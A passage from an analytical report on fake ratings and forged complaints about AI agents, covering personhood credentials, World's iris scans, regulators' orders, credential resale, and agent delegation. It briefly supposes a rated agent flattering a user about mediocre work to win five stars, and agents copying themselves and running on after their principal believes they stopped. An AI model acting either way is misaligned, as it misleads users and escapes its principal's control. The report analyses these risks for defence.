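Anyone who could answer both questions could divide one answer by the other and get *x*, so only someone who knows *x* can be sure of passing. An impostor can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they fail half the time and have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 40 rounds. The site learns nothing about *x*, because each answer it sees is a random number.

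Anna's phone proves in a similar way that she knows a secret whose commitment is on the issuer's list, and that *N* comes from that secret and this service's name. The phone can derive the coin tosses from a hash of its own messages instead of waiting for the site to make them, so it only has to send one proof.

These credentials would ease the conflict between filtering and anonymity on the ERC-8004 registries, where clients can filter raters only by identifying them. A client could accept one rating per credential without knowing who gave it. However, each rating comes from a blockchain wallet with a public history, so to stay anonymous Anna would have to post through an intermediary or a new wallet that nobody could trace to her. Adler and colleagues also warn that credentials don't prevent other forms of tracking, such as recognising a user's web browser.

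If Anna loses the phone that holds her secret, the issuer can cancel her old commitment and accept a new one, provided it kept a record of which commitment was hers. But her new secret produces new pseudonyms, so a site can't tell that she has already rated an agent. Each replacement therefore lets her rate the same agents again on every site, as does any renewal that changes her secret. The issuer could limit replacements to one a year, or the site could count only ratings made with the current year's credentials.

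### Iris scans and the problem of false matches

The cryptography guarantees one pseudonym per secret. Whether each person has only one secret depends on how well the issuer checks for repeat enrolment.

World does this with the Orb, a spherical device that photographs a person's face and irises. Software converts the iris pattern into a string of digits called an iris code, and the system compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled.

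A uniqueness check compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so it needs a much lower error rate than unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one stored face. If *N* people have enrolled and each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match, a newcomer gets *Np* false matches on average. An error rate of one in ten million would be excellent for a phone, but with 18 million people enrolled, it would produce an average of 1.8 false matches per newcomer. The chance of getting none would be about e^(−1.8), or 17%, so the system would wrongly reject about 83% of honest newcomers as already enrolled.

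With 18 million people enrolled, the false-match rate would have to be about one in 1.8 billion for the system to wrongly reject only 1% of new applicants. Even at that rate, it would have rejected about 90,000 honest applicants while growing from nothing to 18 million people. With eight billion people enrolled, a 1% rejection rate would require a false-match rate of about one in 800 billion.

Such rates look achievable if both eyes must match. If errors for the left and right eyes are independent, an error rate of one in ten million for each eye becomes one in 100 trillion for the pair. But this rule also makes it easier to enrol twice, because a cheat only has to spoil the image of one eye, perhaps with a patterned contact lens. If the check misses 1% of repeat attempts, a provider that sends 1,000 enrolled people back to the Orb gets only about ten extra credentials, though it could get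 more if the operator lets people keep trying.

### Other ways to check that someone is new

A government has usually checked for duplicates before it issues a tax number or a passport, so another issuer can rely on that check. Adler and colleagues suggest, for example, that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. The weak point is proving that a document belongs to the person presenting it. AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals sell photos of real people holding up their passports. Reading the signed chip in a modern passport is much safer than checking a photo, but it shows only that someone has the passport. Some people also hold two passports, and others have no documents.

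In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", which give each person one token without using documents or biometrics. Everyone gathers before a fixed time, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives a token on the way out. Parties in different towns have to take place at the same time so that nobody can attend two. The method works like Douceur's simultaneous tests, with each person's single body as the limited resource.

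Maria Borge, Ford and colleagues developed the idea in 2017 as the basis for a cryptocurrency in which each attendee would receive an equal share of new coins. The organisers don't have to store biometrics or identity documents, because they check only that each person is present at a given place and time. However, dishonest organisers could issue tokens to people who weren't there, and attendees in other towns would have trouble noticing. The method also excludes people who are ill, at work or far from a gathering, and they would miss out again at every renewal.

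In social vouching, existing members vouch for new ones. Ide and Sharma compare systems including BrightID, which analyses a network of social connections, and Proof of Humanity, which relies on vouching and charges for registration. In both, an attacker can persuade honest members to vouch for invented people, which is the weakness described earlier for trust links. Proof of Humanity also asks applicants for a video of themselves, but this is weaker evidence now that AI can generate one. The video is public, so the system offers less privacy than Adler and colleagues' definition requires.

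Idena, a blockchain project, tests people instead of checking their biometrics or social connections. All participants solve puzzles during the same short session, so a person solving them for one account has no time to solve them for another. The puzzles require common sense about what is happening in a set of pictures, which software used to handle badly. The test works like Douceur's computing puzzle, but the scarce resource is human attention. A current AI model could probably pass it, and an attacker could run a thousand copies at once, so limited human attention would no longer stop one person from holding many accounts.

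*Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2020 review by Divya Siddarth and colleagues, covered many of these systems while they were new. They argued that official documents only move the question to who verifies the verifier, and looked instead to methods in which people judge one another. Those methods depend on people being better than software at puzzles, conversation or appearing on video. Adler and colleagues, writing four years later, rely on their view that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Iris scans, documents obtained in person and gatherings take advantage of those limits better than anything a person can do through a screen.

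### Where people can use them

World has gone furthest in adding its credential to ordinary products. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. World ID for Zoom compares the Orb's photograph of the user's face with a new selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the user's picture. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. World also offers to put Orbs in clients' offices so staff can enrol there.

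*World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that World launched a package for financial firms on the same day but named no bank that uses it. An upgrade in April had added an integration with the dating app Tinder and tools for ticket sales. The new package also lets a person delegate proofs to an AI agent, which the next section covers.

The Zoom badge only has to show that the person on the call is the one who enrolled, which takes a one-to-one comparison. It would work nearly as well if some people had enrolled twice. Ticket sales are closer to ratings, because a limit of four tickets per person fails if a reseller can enrol as fifty people.

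World has also published the software for making proofs on a phone. McConvey (2026) says in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that the toolkit is meant to simplify zero-knowledge proofs for age checks, digital identity and similar uses. This makes a credential system easier to build, but a new issuer would still need a way to enrol people.

Governments could enrol far more people. Adler and colleagues mention British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant example. In the European Union, Regulation 2024/1183 requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Holders can use it to prove single facts from official documents, such as being over 18, and to appear under a pseudonym. To serve as a personhood credential, a wallet would also have to limit each holder to one pseudonym per site, so that they can't rate repeatedly,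 without letting sites or governments link a person's pseudonyms. Existing national schemes often have a different purpose. Estonia's identity card, for instance, lets people sign contracts online with a signature meant to show who signed.

### Regulators' orders against World

World began as Worldcoin, which gave cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their eyes. Several authorities decided that this payment invalidated people's consent. According to Torpey, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin entities in May 2025 to delete the biometric data they had collected there. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission ordered World's developer, Tools for Humanity, to stop processing data on similar grounds. Inquirer's *World App, Orb ordered to stop PH data processing* quotes the local operator's reply that the order could deprive millions of Filipinos of protection from scams and "AI-driven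 fraud".

Colombia has permanently closed World's operation there. *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures* (Biometric Update) reports nearly two million registrations in the country by September 2025, although not everyone who registers necessarily has an iris scan. The regulator ordered the closure a month later. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that the regulator rejected the final appeal in June 2026 and that World must delete all the iris codes it collected in Colombia.

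In a January 2026 letter to Spain's data protection agency, which AEPD (2026) reproduces, Tools for Humanity said it would offer World users in Spain services and subscriptions instead of tokens. That might not satisfy Colombia, whose ruling objected to economic incentives in general. Without a reward, enrolment would depend on how many services accept the credential, and services have little reason to accept it until many people have enrolled.

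The right to erasure creates a more basic conflict. Bavaria's data protection authority (BayLDA), which led the European investigation, ordered World in December 2024 to let users delete their iris data. *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (BayLDA, 2024) describes the order as enforcing a fundamental right. The full decision (BayLDA, 2025) records the Worldcoin Foundation's reply that letting users demand erasure would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system.

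The foundation has a point, because if Anna deletes her iris code and enrols again, the Orb registers her as a new person. She gets a new secret and new pseudonyms, so she can rate every agent again or return to a site that suspended her. The issuer could prevent people from holding two credentials at once by waiting until the old one expired before erasing their iris code, but a patient person could still escape a bad record every year.

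World says its technical protections have made the data anonymous. Since May 2024 it has split each iris code into shares that look random on their own. Separate parties then compare codes by computing on the shares, without reassembling any code. The foundation had previously stored iris codes in plain text for nearly ten months, and BayLDA reprimanded it for this. In the arrangement BayLDA examined, two of the parties were the foundation's own subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, and the protection consisted partly of a contract that penalised merging the shares. Tools for Humanity later introduced a revised method that it says anonymises the data as soon as it leaves the Orb.

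Colombia's regulator rejected the argument that splitting or encrypting biometric data makes it anonymous when the system can still single out an individual. AEPD also concluded that the iris codes appeared to be biometric data, since their purpose is to confirm that a person hasn't registered before. This reasoning would apply to any issuer that uses biometrics to check uniqueness, however good its cryptography, because the check has to single people out.

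Some authorities also doubt that World needs iris scans. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection "unnecessary and excessive" in 2024, and GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports a similar finding in the Philippines. AEPD said the company must consider whether a non-biometric alternative would work as well. It added that identifying a person among many people needs a much stronger justification than comparing them with their own stored data, which is often less intrusive. But a rating system would need the more intrusive check to stop someone from enrolling twice.

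These orders haven't stopped World everywhere. It appealed against the Bavarian decision and can keep operating until the court rules, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. Spain had already imposed a ban of up to three months in March 2024, after complaints that World collected data from minors and prevented users from withdrawing consent, according to AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024). World planned to return in February 2026 with a site in Barcelona, but MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that it postponed the launch after a new warning from AEPD.

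### Are they worth the cost?

The main argument for credentials is that they make fake ratings harder to produce. An attacker who wants 20 fake ratings has to find 20 enrolled people who will cooperate, instead of buying 20 accounts for $2. Some people will rent out their credentials, as the next section describes, but each can supply only one per issuer. Suspensions also become more effective, because a suspended rater can't open another account. Ordinary majority voting becomes reasonable again, since the impossibility results for voting rules assume that people can vote more than once.

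Critics' first objection is that credentials exclude honest people. Suppose an agent has 400 honest ratings, but only 20 of those raters hold a credential. If the site ignores everyone else, an attacker needs 20 fake ratings instead of 400 to raise the average from 80 to 90. The attack may still be harder, because the attacker now needs 20 real people, whereas 400 ordinary accounts would cost only $40. But the site loses 95% of its honest ratings, and the remaining raters may not be typical. Early adopters of an iris-scanning app, for example, probably use agents differently from most people.

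Accepting credentials from several kinds of issuer would reduce this problem, because someone without a passport might be willing to attend a gathering or scan an iris. The site could also keep counting ratings from people without credentials but limit their combined weight to, say, 10% of the score, as with the new accounts discussed earlier. A later section covers anonymous complainants.

The surveillance objection applies mainly to enrolment. A well-designed credential reveals almost nothing when used, but getting one may require giving an iris scan or a passport to an organisation that could lose it, misuse it or come under government pressure. People can't replace their irises after a leak. Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people and found them sceptical of personhood credentials, partly because a new technology might carry unknown risks.

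Adler and colleagues reply that the likely alternative is worse. If AI-run accounts overwhelm online services, those services may start demanding legal names, which would link people's identities to everything they do online. This is a good argument for credentials on sites that would otherwise ask for a passport. It is weaker for sites that now ask for nothing, because they have less reason not to require a proof if it is quick and anonymous. People might then need an issuer's approval to join discussions that were once open to everyone.

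That would give issuers a lot of power. An issuer could refuse someone a credential, cancel one it had already issued, or shut down and leave its holders without one. It could also invent people by adding, say, 10,000 false commitments to its list. A rating site couldn't tell their ratings from honest ones, because the proof that hides a rater's identity also hides whether the rater exists.

Ide and Sharma's participants suggested government supervision of issuers, but a government may want to promote one company's agents or silence their critics. Having several issuers helps people refused by one of them, but gives an attacker more organisations to corrupt. A site can limit the damage by capping the combined weight of each issuer's credentials. It could also require issuers to let outsiders audit enrolment, and it could compare the number of credentials with the number of people who could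 plausibly have enrolled. It is easy to catch an issuer that has certified 300,000 residents in a town of 200,000, but probably not one that has added 500 false residents, and 500 votes would be enough to change the score of almost any agent on today's registries.

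## What personhood credentials do not settle

Suppose an issuer never enrols anyone twice and never invents a person. A rating site that accepts its credentials can then count one judgment per credential. This gives a fair count of what people think of an agent only if four other things are true:

- the person who enrolled still controls the credential;
- that person decided on the judgment and believes it;
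- the site accepts only one issuer;
- the raters are people.

None of these is safe to assume. People have already rented out their accounts on a scale that undermined one whole system.

### People who prove they are human for somebody else

The best-documented case is Idena, a blockchain that tests people with puzzles. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces what happened there from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, which the paper criticises, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens.

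Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six of these puzzles in the same two minutes. The paper estimates that an unusually quick person could maintain two accounts, or very rarely three. It also reports that bots failed to create fake accounts during those years.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of everything an account earned, and withdrawing that money cancelled the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the secret key could withdraw the money after the sale and leave the buyer with an unverified account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

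Operators on Idena evaded this by paying people to keep coming back. These people solved the puzzles, while the operator held the key and collected the rewards. Some participants used altered software that hid the key from them. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 paid people. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts.

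Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. They found signs in every pool that an outsider held the keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at the same moment. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, so the 31 pools amounted to 23 separate entities. By May 2022, these entities controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

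The blockchain can't show what operators told people or paid them. Some participants may have knowingly handed over their keys to save trouble. Partly because they found little advertising by operators and few disputes, Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most participants didn't understand the arrangement. Whether the owners understood or agreed makes little difference to a rating system, because an operator who holds an account's key decides what rating the account gives.

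A round of puzzles took about 15 minutes and earned a median of $14. At the paper's estimated median wages, 15 minutes of work paid about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia. An operator could therefore pay several times the local wage and still keep most of the reward. An operator who already holds accounts to collect rewards could also rate agents from those accounts at almost no extra cost, so fake ratings might cost less than an estimate based on wages.

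World has had trouble with resale. In 2023, Gizmodo reported a claim by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. The company replied that the trade involved World IDs, not iris scans, and Biometric Update reported that the company had detected several hundred such cases. *Paradigm's ZachXBT Alleges Sam Altman's Worldcoin (WLD) of Scam* (Singh, 2026) describes a screenshot, posted by the investigator ZachXBT, of verified accounts on sale from 50 cents each. An advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts worked or that anyone could buy them in bulk, so 50 cents is best treated as a low estimate of the price.

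### What an attack with real credentials costs

If an attack needs *k* reports and a credential costs *r* to rent, the attack costs *k* × *r*. Rental prices aren't public, so the table uses the two sale prices and compares them with the ten-cent price of the ordinary accounts discussed earlier.

| Attack | Ordinary accounts at $0.10 | Credentials at $0.50 | Credentials at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reports, enough to hide a skill under ClawHub's early rule | $0.40 | $2 | $120 |
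| 20 ratings, to raise an agent with 20 honest ratings from 80 to 90 | $2 | $10 | $600 |
| 2,000 ratings, to do the same to an agent with 2,000 honest ratings | $200 | $1,000 | $60,000 |

Suppose a provider has 20 honest ratings, and a score of 90 would be worth $500 to it. Personhood credentials would stop the provider from reaching that score with fake ratings if each credential cost $30 to buy, but not if each cost 50 cents.

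A credential's sale price overstates the cost of each rating, because a buyer can use the same credential to rate many agents. An attacker who bought 20 credentials for $10 in total could inflate the ratings of 50 agents for 20 cents per agent. The site could see that the same 20 raters were behind all 50 scores only if each person had one pseudonym for the whole site, not one per agent.

World plans to let people change their keys and recover lost accounts, according to DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*. Recovery could discourage account sales in the same way as Idena's locked money, because the seller might take the account back. It would do little to deter somebody who rents a credential for one rating, because they don't need it afterwards.

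Frequent checks have a similar weakness. Adler and colleagues recommend them to guard against theft and transfer, but Idena checked people every few weeks and the operators paid them to turn up. Limiting the number of accounts per credential helps more. Without a limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people repeatedly prove they are human and hand each new account to an AI. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs this way. With a limit, the farm has to find another person once it has used up one person's allowance.

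### Real signers and invented complaints

A person who keeps full control of a credential can still sign something false, or something they haven't read. Adler and colleagues accept that a verified user could post misleading AI-written text, but reply that it won't spread far without other accounts to amplify it. That is a good answer for one person acting alone, but a weaker one for an organisation whose followers can amplify the text.

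Suppose a company that competes with a coding agent has 300 employees, customers and investors willing to help it. The company asks a language model for 300 complaints, each about a different project and a different lost file, and each supporter signs one with their own credential. The site receives 300 complaints from 300 real people, and nothing in the wording connects them. All of them originated with the company, even though every credential is genuine and none was rented.

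A personhood credential can't show whether the signer supplied the facts and decided to complain, which is what matters. Someone who lost files might ask a chatbot to write the complaint because they don't write well in English, and the complaint would still be theirs, so a ban on AI-written complaints would be the wrong response. A credential does put the signer at risk, because a site that catches a false complaint can suspend them permanently, but an employee who signs whatever the boss sends round may consider that risk small.

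### Persuading people to complain

An attacker might not need anyone to lie. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

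The AI systems moved opinion about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, moved it 8.3 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which was which, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

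The effect also extended to donations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about complaints, because nobody in them accused anyone. The participants were survey volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, and the money they gave away was a small bonus that went to a good cause. Someone who knows that an agent did its job properly may be much harder to persuade to say otherwise. People who don't know what happened are more plausible targets. For example, a user who has noticed a missing file might accept a detailed but false explanation of how the agent deleted it.

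Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is also hard to get strangers to spend 14 minutes in a text conversation. The rated agent doesn't have this problem, because its users are already talking to it. After mediocre work, it could tell the user at length that the task was difficult and had gone well, and then ask for five stars. The rating would come from a real person who sincerely believed it.

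When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A rating given on the day of the persuasion stays in the score after the opinion has faded, which is a reason to give old ratings less weight or ask people to confirm them, though many honest raters would probably ignore a request to confirm.

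### More issuers, more votes

A site that accepts several issuers lets one person submit several ratings. Adler and colleagues say that a site could also let each credential verify more than one account, such as three. If a site accepts *m* issuers and allows *a* accounts per credential, one person can submit up to *a* × *m* ratings, or 15 with five issuers and three accounts per credential.

Most honest people won't use every credential they could get, so attackers' share of the ratings grows with each issuer a site accepts. Suppose 1,000 honest people rate an agent once each, and 100 attackers enrol with every accepted issuer. If the site allows one account per credential, the attackers supply 9% of the ratings with one issuer, 33% with five, and 50% with ten, at which point even a median no longer protects the score.

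An attacker who buys credentials can choose the cheapest issuer. If one issuer's credentials sell for $30 and another's for 50 cents, a site that accepts both is about as easy to attack as one that accepts only the 50-cent credentials. The site can limit the damage by capping the combined weight of feedback from each issuer's credential holders, but it has to know which issuers are lax to set the caps well.

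Issuers could restore the limit of one per person by comparing their lists of enrolled people, but that would create something close to the single powerful database that Adler and colleagues want to avoid. World may soon face this choice within its own system. The engineer interviewed by DefiLlama said future versions of World's tools for agents would accept passports with chips as well as Orb scans. If World counts each scan or passport separately, someone with an Orb scan and two passports could have three votes. If it counts them together, it needs a way to link a person's passports to their iris code.

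### Agents that carry a person's credential

Many of the raters in this report are programs, which can't hold a personhood credential themselves. With delegation, an agent can instead prove that a verified person stands behind it, without revealing who. World released a test version of such a system, AgentKit, in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

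One of the services that uses it is Exa, a search engine for AI agents. Exa's *World AgentKit* guide describes the procedure:

1. The owner registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a public blockchain program that links wallets to verified people. The owner confirms this once in World's app.
2. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa asks for payment, but also sends a message that the agent can sign instead.
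3. The agent signs the message with its wallet's secret key.
4. Exa looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets an anonymous code for the person behind it.
5. Exa provides the search for free if that person's agents have made fewer than 100 free searches between them that month. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

In June, World used the same method to distribute 500 hats, at most one per verified person. Buyers' agents found the shop and placed the orders, and Unchained reports that nobody could claim extra hats by creating extra agents. A rating site could limit ratings in the same way.

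The proof shows that a person once agreed to back this wallet, but not that the person knows what the agent is doing now. A rented credential is therefore more useful to an attacker, who needs the holder for only one confirmation. After that, the agent can rate thousands of providers by itself, whereas Idena's operators had to bring people back every few weeks.

Delegation may also weaken privacy. AgentBook is public and links each agent's wallet to a code for its owner, so different services can apparently see that two agents have the same owner. Using a different pseudonym for each service would prevent that.

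An engineer at World told DefiLlama that Moltbook had influenced AgentKit's design, because some people on Moltbook pretended to be bots and others ran large networks of bots. AgentKit could expose the networks, but a person posing as a bot would pass its check.

Reid and colleagues want to tie every agent to a verified principal and limit each person to one root credential. They find that the technical standards mostly exist but that no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has little reason to identify anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no issuer. Cancelling credentials is also a problem, because current systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit an agent meant to run for months.

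### How many votes for 88 agents?

Moltbook had 88 registered agents for every human owner. Suppose one owner has 88 agents, all linked to the same personhood credential, and each agent rates a translation service 100 out of 100. Twenty other owners have one agent each, and their ratings average 80. The service's score is 96 if the site counts every agent and 81 if it counts each owner once.

One vote per owner seems right for deciding which service deserves a badge, since running more agents doesn't entitle anyone to more say. It is less clearly right for a score meant to show how often the service makes mistakes. If the 88 agents ordered 88 different translations, their owner has seen far more of the service's work than anyone else.

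The formula for the effective number of raters gives a result in between. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 88 agents count as about nine raters and the score is 86. If the correlation is 0.53, as it was for AI judges from the same model family, they count as only about two. But the formula assumes that the errors are honest, and a dishonest owner can tell all 88 agents what to say.

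An in-between rule also makes votes cheaper for attackers. If 88 agents under one owner count as nine raters, an attacker who buys one credential for 50 cents gets nine votes at under six cents each, less than the ten cents an ordinary account would cost.

It would be safer to average each owner's ratings first and then average those scores across owners. If three of the 88 translations were bad, the owner's single vote would reflect them. The site could show the number of jobs separately, for example "21 owners, 108 jobs", and give an owner extra weight only for jobs with proof of interaction that is expensive to fake.

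Any such rule depends on knowing which agents belong together. Operators on Idena revealed this about their accounts when it benefited them. From March 2021, they could declare their accounts as a pool, which then had one vote however many accounts it contained. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts contained about 61% of all accounts but had only 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted having fewer votes because a declared pool needed one continuously running computer instead of one per account, and they wanted the rewards more than the votes.

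Someone who wants to rig ratings will leave their agents unlinked, so the site has to give unlinked agents little or no weight. Adler and colleagues expect that once owners of trustworthy agents can prove they are real, most will do so, and agents without such proof will look suspicious. Until people who run their own agents have an issuer to turn to, this would be unfair to them.

### Companies, shared agents and agents with no clear principal

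A company isn't a person, so it can't enrol. If one employee registers all of a company's 88 purchasing agents, the company gets one vote, the same as a hobbyist. If 88 employees register one each, it gets 88 votes, even though one manager may have chosen all the ratings. Employees may find it hard to refuse when their manager asks for a quick confirmation in an app.

A site could instead link a company's agents to its legal registration and count companies separately from people. This works for an ordinary business with one registration. But a large group may have hundreds of subsidiaries, and anyone can set up a new company for a fee, so registration limits votes only to the extent that the fee deters people from setting up extra companies.

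Shared agents cause the reverse problem. If five people use a household agent that one of them registered, the site counts five people's experience as one vote. A commercial assistant might have a million users, each of whom is its principal for their own tasks. Counting the assistant once would ignore nearly all of them, but giving it a million votes would let its operator control them all by changing one instruction.

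Attaching the credential to each rating instead of to the agent would handle both cases better. The person whose task it was would approve the rating, and it would count as theirs. Many people would approve without reading, but they would have a chance to object. The operator also couldn't submit ratings for users who hadn't approved them.

Some agents have no clear principal. A person's agent may hire a second agent, which hires a third, and only the third deals with the service it rates. *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, says existing systems can identify software or a device but keep no lasting record of the person who authorised it or of the chain of delegation. If the chain is intact, the vote belongs to the person at the start of it, but if a link is missing, the site can't tell whether that person has already voted.

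Reid and colleagues also consider agents that copy themselves and keep running after their principal believes they have stopped. No person vouches for such an agent's ratings, so a site loses little by excluding them from the score. A complaint from such an agent could still be true, and the site would need to check it like any other.

### Does the limit have to be perfect?

Defenders of credentials can accept most of this and still argue that credentials are worthwhile. A limit can do a lot of good just by making extra identities harder to get. On Moltbook, one person could register a million agents in minutes. On Idena, the largest operator had roughly 1,500 accounts after almost three years, about a tenth of the total, and had to keep paying people to turn up.

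Robust counting works much better under such a limit. If Idena's accounts had been rating an agent, and the three largest operators had given it the top score from their 19% of the accounts, the median would have moved only to the 62nd percentile of the other ratings. If all 23 operators had done this together with their 40%, it would have moved to the 83rd. That is a serious distortion, but with free identities the attacker could have set the median to any score.

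The argument is strongest for very large attacks. Adler and colleagues cite nearly 18 million bot-generated comments sent to a US regulator's 2017 consultation on internet rules. World had verified nearly 18 million people by March 2026, according to The Defiant, so an attack of that size would need almost every credential World had issued. Even if the price stayed at 50 cents per credential, which seems unlikely with so much demand, the attack would cost about $9 million.

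Personhood credentials offer much weaker protection where a few reports are enough to determine a score. Most agents on the ERC-8004 registries have no ratings, so one rented credential could set an agent's whole score. Credentials can also make a fake rating more valuable. If customers give ten times as much weight to a rating marked "verified human", an attacker who pays five times as much for it gets twice the influence per dollar.

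An engineer at World expects the most robust systems to combine credentials with payments. A site could copy Exa by giving each person a few free ratings a month and charging for more. This would nearly match Wagman and Conitzer's assumption that a first vote is free and extra votes cost money. However, someone who rented a credential would also get its free ratings.

Whether the limit is strong enough for a given site depends mainly on how much an attacker has to pay for a credential. Published prices range from 50 cents to $30, and a site could check the current price by trying to buy some credentials itself. If 20 working credentials cost $10 and a better score is worth $500 to the attacker, the site needs other defences as well.

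## Complaints and accusations against AI agents

Credentials, trust links and robust averages limit how much one party can add to a total. These limits help less with complaints, because one true complaint can be enough to justify action.

Complainants also tend to have more to lose than raters. An employee who reports that the company's purchasing agent conceals refunds may be accusing the manager who installed it, and may be willing to do so only if anonymous. Many people never report a harm at all. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) cites a survey in which only 7% of students who had experienced harassment at American colleges told a college employee. The rate for faults in AI agents may be quite different, but any low rate helps a forger. If 2% of the people an agent harms complain, 200 harmed people produce about four complaints, which five fake accounts can outnumber.

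Forged complaints can get an innocent agent suspended, as four accounts could under ClawHub's early rule. They can also be so numerous that nobody reads the true ones. The forgery ceiling described earlier addresses the first problem, provided the platform respects it and doesn't suspend agents based only on the number of complaints. It doesn't help with the second, because forgeries can bury true complaints without being believed. The provider of a faulty agent has the clearest motive to bury complaints.

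### How a flood hides true complaints

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 complaints in a day, 100 of them true and 9,900 forged, and its staff can read 200. If they pick at random, they will read about two true ones. A filter that passes 90% of true complaints and 5% of forged ones leaves 90 true and 495 forged, and discards ten true complaints unread. If staff then read 200 of the remaining 585 at random, they will find about 31 true ones.

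The attacker can respond to the filter by sending more forgeries or better ones.

| Situation | Complaints that reach staff | True ones read in a day |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 2 |
| Filter passes 90% of true and 5% of forged complaints | 585 | 31 |
| Same filter, twice as many forgeries | 1,080 | 17 |
| Same filter, better forgeries, half of which pass | 5,040 | 4 |

With a language model, either response costs the attacker very little, while the platform would have to hire more staff or build a better filter to get back to 31.

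A flood of false complaints is most effective at hiding reports of rare, serious harms. If all 100 true complaints describe the same fault, staff who read at random have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one, although they still have to recognise it as true. If only one person knows about a leak, staff have a 2% chance of reading that person's complaint without the filter and about a 31% chance with it.

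Staff can save time by grouping complaints about the same agent and fault, then reading a few from each group. This works against an attacker who sends 9,900 versions of one accusation, but not against one who spreads the accusations over hundreds of agents and faults. Spot checks on the discarded complaints would find very few true ones, since staff would have to read about 940 complaints for each true one. It would take less work to tell complainants that the filter rejected their complaints and let them add evidence.

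### Three floods

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, or about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old student had filed 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million.

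Both sides carried out Sybil attacks, but they got their names differently. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the student used automated software and fake names. The industry group had hired firms to collect comments from real people, but the firms made up comments and put real people's names on them without consent. One firm copied details from a data breach, and Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* describes a comment in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. Checking that each name belonged to a real person would have caught the student's comments but missed many of the industry's. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud.

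The role of false identities is much less clear at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards people's complaints to the companies concerned. The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 complaints. The CFPB attributes the increase to several overlapping causes, including firms that promise to repair people's credit, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that act for individuals.

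Companies sent back about 469,800 complaints in 2025 as suspected fraud, about 8% of those they received. These returns aren't a count of Sybil identities, because the category also covers customers suspected of defrauding the company itself, and a single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of them. For 5.4 million complaints, companies confirmed that the person named was a customer and gave a substantive answer, but that customer may not have written the complaint or even known about it, as the FCC case shows. Still, the CFPB mostly attributes the flood of complaints to third parties who prompt or represent real customers. If that's right, relatively few of the people named were invented, though the complaints may have come from far fewer sources than the number of names suggests.

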